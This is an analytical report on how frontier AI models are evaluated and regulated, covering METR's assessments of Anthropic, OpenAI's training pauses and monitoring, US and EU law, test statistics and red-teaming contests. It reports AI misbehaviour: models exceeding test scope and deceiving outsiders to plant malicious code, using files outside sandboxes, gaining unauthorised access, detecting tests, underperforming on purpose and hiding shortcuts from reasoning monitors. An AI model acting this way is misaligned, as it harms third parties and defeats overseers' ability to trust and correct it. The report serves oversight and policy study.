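The best evidence that government tests change products is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published in September 2025. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these led to engineering fixes.

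Practice changed quickly in this case, partly because the developer could reproduce each flaw and repair it easily. A finding that a model sometimes ignores its instructions is harder to act on, because no one knows how to fix that in a day and the obvious response is to delay a product worth a great deal of money.

### How much METR can see and publish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, investigates whether AI models could escape human control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on trial risk assessments, and METR says they have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

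METR has no legal right to any of this access, so it negotiates terms each time. They varied a lot during 2026.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies, May | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but not edit the report |
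| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | The model for ten business days, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview | Review and edit METR's summary, with METR approving the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal version of the report | Veto or redact the review (Anthropic did neither) |
| Assessment of research speed-up at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, with METR free to disclose that it had |

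The terms for the first row come from METR's summary of the Mythos test, which Anthropic printed in the model's system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests. METR picked a few tasks of its own but acknowledged in the summary that it relied mainly on information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Readers who see an outside evaluator's name in the system card might assume the test was more independent than ten days and a questionnaire allowed.

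The October review was also limited because it relied only on Anthropic's own report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic has since given a METR team "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they examine. It also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

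METR took no payment for the Mythos test or the November assessment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It still needs companies to give it access. METR has not written superficial reviews, though these would be the safest way to keep that access.

In May, for example, METR criticised Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

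Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR, an outside reviewer, found its safety argument inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. A review completed after a model's release can improve the next safety argument, but it comes too late to delay that model's release.

### The November assessment of Anthropic

In its largest investigation, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors may improve faster than anyone can test them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR conducted about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

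They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are.

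Someone with only these numbers could reasonably believe that the speed-up was either slight or dramatic. METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

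Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting the methods behind the speed-up, since publishing them could spread what METR was worried about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and a reader can't tell which motive explains a given redaction.

The investigation uncovered uncertainty that Anthropic's public statements had obscured. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just under 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and considered an overall speedup above 2 "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

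Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

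Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's report may have prompted the admission, or Anthropic may have been drafting it for investors anyway. Either way, the decision was Anthropic's, because METR could neither declare the threshold crossed on the company's behalf nor slow the research.

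### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's own findings have had larger consequences than any publicly known outside test. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its agents had been involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

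OpenAI then required more monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the work. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, an expense that a company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to take on.

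According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained the Critical threshold. Much of the framework dated from 2023, and the revision was meant to cover risks during training that the old version had neglected, so it may well have made the framework stricter. But a company that can revise its own threshold as a model approaches it is in much the same position as the British police chiefs who raised their match threshold and lowered it a month later.

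Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by late September Anthropic too had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. During that pause it held back a new version of its main model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont describes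 a delay, but the Otago Daily Times headlined its report *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

This is the clearest case of a safety concern keeping a frontier model from the public, and no law required OpenAI to hold the model back. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss the company's testing as only a way to gain legitimacy. But OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result, so if a later version passes, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the bar.

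### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

On 18 November the company described its current process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model passes through three stages:

1. During research, it runs in an isolated environment without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the isolation for weaknesses, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
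2. Before employees can use it, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended, and then monitors it closely.
3. Before customers can use it, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and against misbehaviour on a large scale.

Moving from one stage to the next requires a review. The 35 seconds is somewhat reassuring, but it is measured from when somebody gives the order to pause. On the August timetable, an hour could pass between the system flagging a problem and staff deciding to pause, or longer if the monitors missed the problem at first.

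OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments of the kind California requires from makers of driverless cars. In its September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It also wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This requirement would apply earlier than most proposed regulation, which is sensible because some of the year's incidents happened during tests.

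Those car makers submit their safety cases to a regulator that can refuse them a permit. OpenAI reviews its own safety cases, so the reviewers work for the company that wants approval.

### What the law requires, and three bills that would add a power to block

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar and was due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause was the closest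 either state came to making release conditional on safety, but the governor's negotiated changes removed it.

The EU's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before release, but the European Commission can demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. Its powers to enforce this were due to begin in August 2026.

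OpenAI responded to the Californian and European rules with a document separate from its main safety framework. OpenAI (2026) says the main framework also includes practices that the law does not require. It says the legal document covers released models, but covers internal models only in some cases, such as when a model might get around human oversight.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would go beyond disclosure, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, reports that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

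| Law or bill | What it adds | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | None |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Compulsory testing and risk reduction | Can restrict or withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Could block a dangerous model |
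| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Release would wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Could block a model and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Only the MONITOR Act would clearly require government approval before any advanced model is released. The difference between requiring approval and letting a regulator block a release matters most when the evidence is unclear or the evaluators are late. If the regulator only has the power to block, the developer can release the model unless the regulator finds a good enough reason to stop it in time, so some dangerous models will be released. If the developer needs approval, it must wait until the regulator is satisfied, which will delay some harmless models.

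A gate on public release may also come at the wrong time. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face hack by restricting its research systems, which such a gate would not have covered. The SAFE AI Act seems better suited to this problem because its evaluators would already be inside the company. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and frontier models change a lot in that time.

### Whether testing should stay voluntary

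Supporters of voluntary testing can point to the access it has already given evaluators. CAISI received unreleased models with the safeguards removed, and METR interviewed Anthropic's researchers and read their internal data. If companies feared that an unfavourable report would block a product, they might hand over only the legal minimum, through lawyers. Voluntary agreements are also quick to change. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and NIST says their flexible drafting lets it respond to rapid advances in AI. Much of the expertise is also at the companies, whose staff are more likely to explain a strange result to someone they regard as a colleague.

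Another reason not to rush into pass marks, Cotra argues, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence first and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safeguards that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and the public could judge whether an evaluator had been too friendly to a company. Virginia's 98% rule, which overlooked false matches, shows the risk of lawmakers choosing a number before they understand the test.

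This is a good argument against a numerical pass mark, but a much weaker one for letting developers decide on access. Voluntary access failed in Britain just when the models were becoming more dangerous. It also lets the company influence what the public learns, as Anthropic did in November when it redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. And the companies are racing one another, so the most careful of them loses time to its rivals.

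A law could require access for evaluators and protect their right to publish their conclusions without setting a required score. California already licenses driverless cars without one. Congress may not need a new law to see what METR saw. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should want the full report. They could read the redacted evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

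## What safety tests of frontier models can measure

Even if Congress read everything Anthropic redacted, it would still need a way to measure whether a model is safe. NIST has an easier job with face recognition, because it knows who is in each photograph, errors are common enough to count, each entry stays the same throughout the test, and developers have never seen the photographs. Safety evaluations of frontier models usually lack at least one of these advantages, and sometimes all four.

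### Deciding what counts as a failure

Tests of dangerous abilities are the safety tests most similar to NIST's. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and it either succeeds or fails. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated attacks with many steps. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

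A success shows that the model can do the task in that setting, but the real world may be harder because the test ranges have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond. A low score shows less, because it may only mean that the testers stopped too early. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), results kept improving as the testers let the model do more computing, up to the largest amount they tried.

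Testing how a model chooses to behave is harder because somebody has to decide what counts as bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's testing of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, the model acted beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into real software by deceiving people unconnected to the test.

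In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model may have been confused, or making excuses for something it was going to do anyway. Clearer instructions might help if it was confused, but probably not if it was making excuses, and no archive of official records can settle which it was.

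Evaluators also have to find the bad behaviour, often in more text than people can read. AISI built an automated monitor to detect models cheating on its tests and checked it against examples that staff had found by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

The failures that matter most may be too rare to turn up in a test at all. Suppose a model fails at random at a rate p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the trials leave open at 95% confidence:

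p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, according to an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The same result is also consistent with a true rate of zero.

| Trials with no failures | Highest rate left open | Failures that rate allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
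| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Whether 3,000 failures are tolerable depends on how much harm they do. A chatbot that gives 3,000 rude answers is a nuisance, but an agent that breaks into 3,000 computer systems is a disaster. Driverless cars raise the same difficulty, but a car company can keep driving until it has enough miles to estimate how often its cars fail.

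The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and safety trials often aren't. Evaluators may write 50 scenarios and run each 20 times. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, those 1,000 runs amount to only about 50 independent trials, and the limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%. The limit would also double if the monitor caught only half of all failures.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how much work it takes to find rare failures. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later noticed, while gathering material for METR, that the scan had missed some transcripts, and that these contained a fourth case. The company then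 searched 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access and had Claude review them. This wider search found the same four cases and no others as bad or worse.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this low rate is limited evidence of safety. The first stage of the search flagged only about 2% of the transcripts, and in most of the others Claude probably had no way to reach an outside system. All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built, after a mistake connected Claude to the open internet. Claude also did the final review, and a model might overlook the same things when reviewing a transcript as it did when acting.

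The failure rate in AISI's test was 9 in 43 (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and evaluators have to guess which settings will matter after release.

### A moving target

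Frontier models change quickly and may keep the same name when they do. The version of Mythos Preview that did so well in May outscored the version Anthropic had launched a month before. The same model can also behave differently with other instructions, tools or safeguards, so a test with the safeguards turned off doesn't measure the product that customers get.

AISI has also built progressively harder tests since 2023 to keep up with the models. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can automate AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for evaluators to learn much from the results. Saturated tests have to be replaced, but replacing them makes progress harder to measure over time, as in the early face recognition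 tests.

### Models that suspect a test

Keeping test data secret helps less with a frontier model than with face recognition software, because the model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. Before 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests were running. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

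Frontier models now often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

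Anthropic says this matters because it makes a model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The same article describes a test in which Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and counted how often they used files or passwords from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better training could explain the drop, but so could a greater ability to notice when it is being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagreed about this question when they compared Mythos 5 with newer models that had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

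A model that thinks it might be in a test doesn't necessarily act differently, so the 96% figure is not a rate of deception. But such suspicion can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean result. Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials and suspects a test in 960 of them. In the worst case, suspicion always makes it behave well, and only the other 40 trials show what it does when it suspects nothing. Those 40 passes leave open a failure rate as high as about 7%.

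Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. This seems right, because the model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. When a model suspects that it is being tested, its bad behaviour is therefore more informative than its good behaviour.

A model might do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities and so seem less capable than it is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers test awareness and deliberate underperformance together in its assessment of whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

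Models detect tests through inconsistent data and tools that respond strangely, so making tests more realistic is an obvious remedy. But a test with a real internet connection can harm real people, and AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer but probably easier to recognise. Monitoring real work, as OpenAI does, largely avoids an artificial setting, but it finds failures only after they have begun.

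### What happened when Google penalised a model's reasoning

Much of this monitoring relies on the text a model writes while working through a problem. Developers typically have one AI model read another's reasoning and review its actions, and evaluators use the same text to check whether a model is treating a task as a possible test. AISI warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

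Google accidentally weakened a safety test during a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026). The run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

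Measuring safety by reading the model's reasoning would have shown a large improvement, but much of the change was in how often the model mentioned its shortcuts. The contestants who capped their forecasts to win NIJ's fairness prize did so deliberately. Google's model could omit its shortcuts from the text without planning to deceive anyone, because training rewards whatever lowers the penalty, including that omission.

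This was a single accident in one company's training, and other models may respond less strongly. Still, Google had no obvious reason to exaggerate the accident, which it gives as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy resembles NIST's secrecy about its photographs, because the reasoning is useful evidence only as long as developers don't train the model to make it look good.

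### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which relied on evidence with all these weaknesses, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It calls severe misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way the company trained these models, and tests of their alignment. It also argues that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that the models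 may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models had indeed been low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

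These judgments are consistent, because an evaluator who doesn't know how a model tends to behave can still be sure that it won't do something it is incapable of doing. But this argument gets weaker with each new model. It also relies on tests that can measure the ability, and some of those have saturated. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence about the models Anthropic has built since July.

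METR called the review "relatively lightweight", and a longer investigation might have made it more confident in the safeguards. But the withheld examples made METR less confident, so there is no particular reason to expect more access would have helped Anthropic's case.

### What public contests for finding failures can show

Some organisers have invited the public to find failures that a developer's own staff might miss. The largest early event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with White House support. Over three days, 2,244 people tried in 50-minute sessions to make eight language models fail, for example by revealing information they were supposed to keep secret, stating falsehoods or producing biased answers. Human judges graded the conversations that contestants submitted. They accepted about 2,700 of more than 17,000 conversations (around 15%)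 as successes, according to the organisers' *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge: Transparency Report* (Humane Intelligence, 2024).

The developers received the results, but the organisers did not publish a ranking of companies by name. This probably made it easier to persuade rivals to take part. It also meant that outsiders couldn't check whether a particular company had fixed what the contestants found.

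In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest with AISI's support to test agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or moving money. Nearly 2,000 people competed for about $170,000 in prizes by trying to make 22 agents break their operators' rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Automated judges assessed most entries, and people were available to review disputes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. When they tried a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much safer.

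About one attempt in 30 succeeded. This rate doesn't measure how often an agent would fail for an ordinary user, because contestants were trying to cause failures and they copied and improved whatever worked. It is also a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed, because an attacker can keep trying.

Gray Swan turned the contest's attacks into a benchmark, which gave developers a way to measure improvement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that a single attack on this kind of test succeeded 4.7% of the time, a lower rate than for the rival models it listed. The rate rose to 33.6% with 10 attempts and 63% with 100. Developers had evidently reduced the weaknesses the contest exposed, but not removed them. Unlike the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI repaired within a day, these weaknesses can reappear in a different form.

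A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, and anybody with access to the same version can usually reproduce it, but no number of failed attacks proves that a model has no weaknesses. The statistical rule of three, which puts an upper limit on a failure rate after a series of trials with no failures, doesn't help because it applies to random trials, and the next attacker is not a random draw from the contestants. That person may have more time, more money or an idea that nobody in the contest had.

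The results for Opus 4.5 illustrate this. If each attack had been an independent trial with a 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some of the model's defences were much stronger than others. In the other 37% of cases the model withstood all 100 attempts, and the test could not show whether a better attack would have worked.
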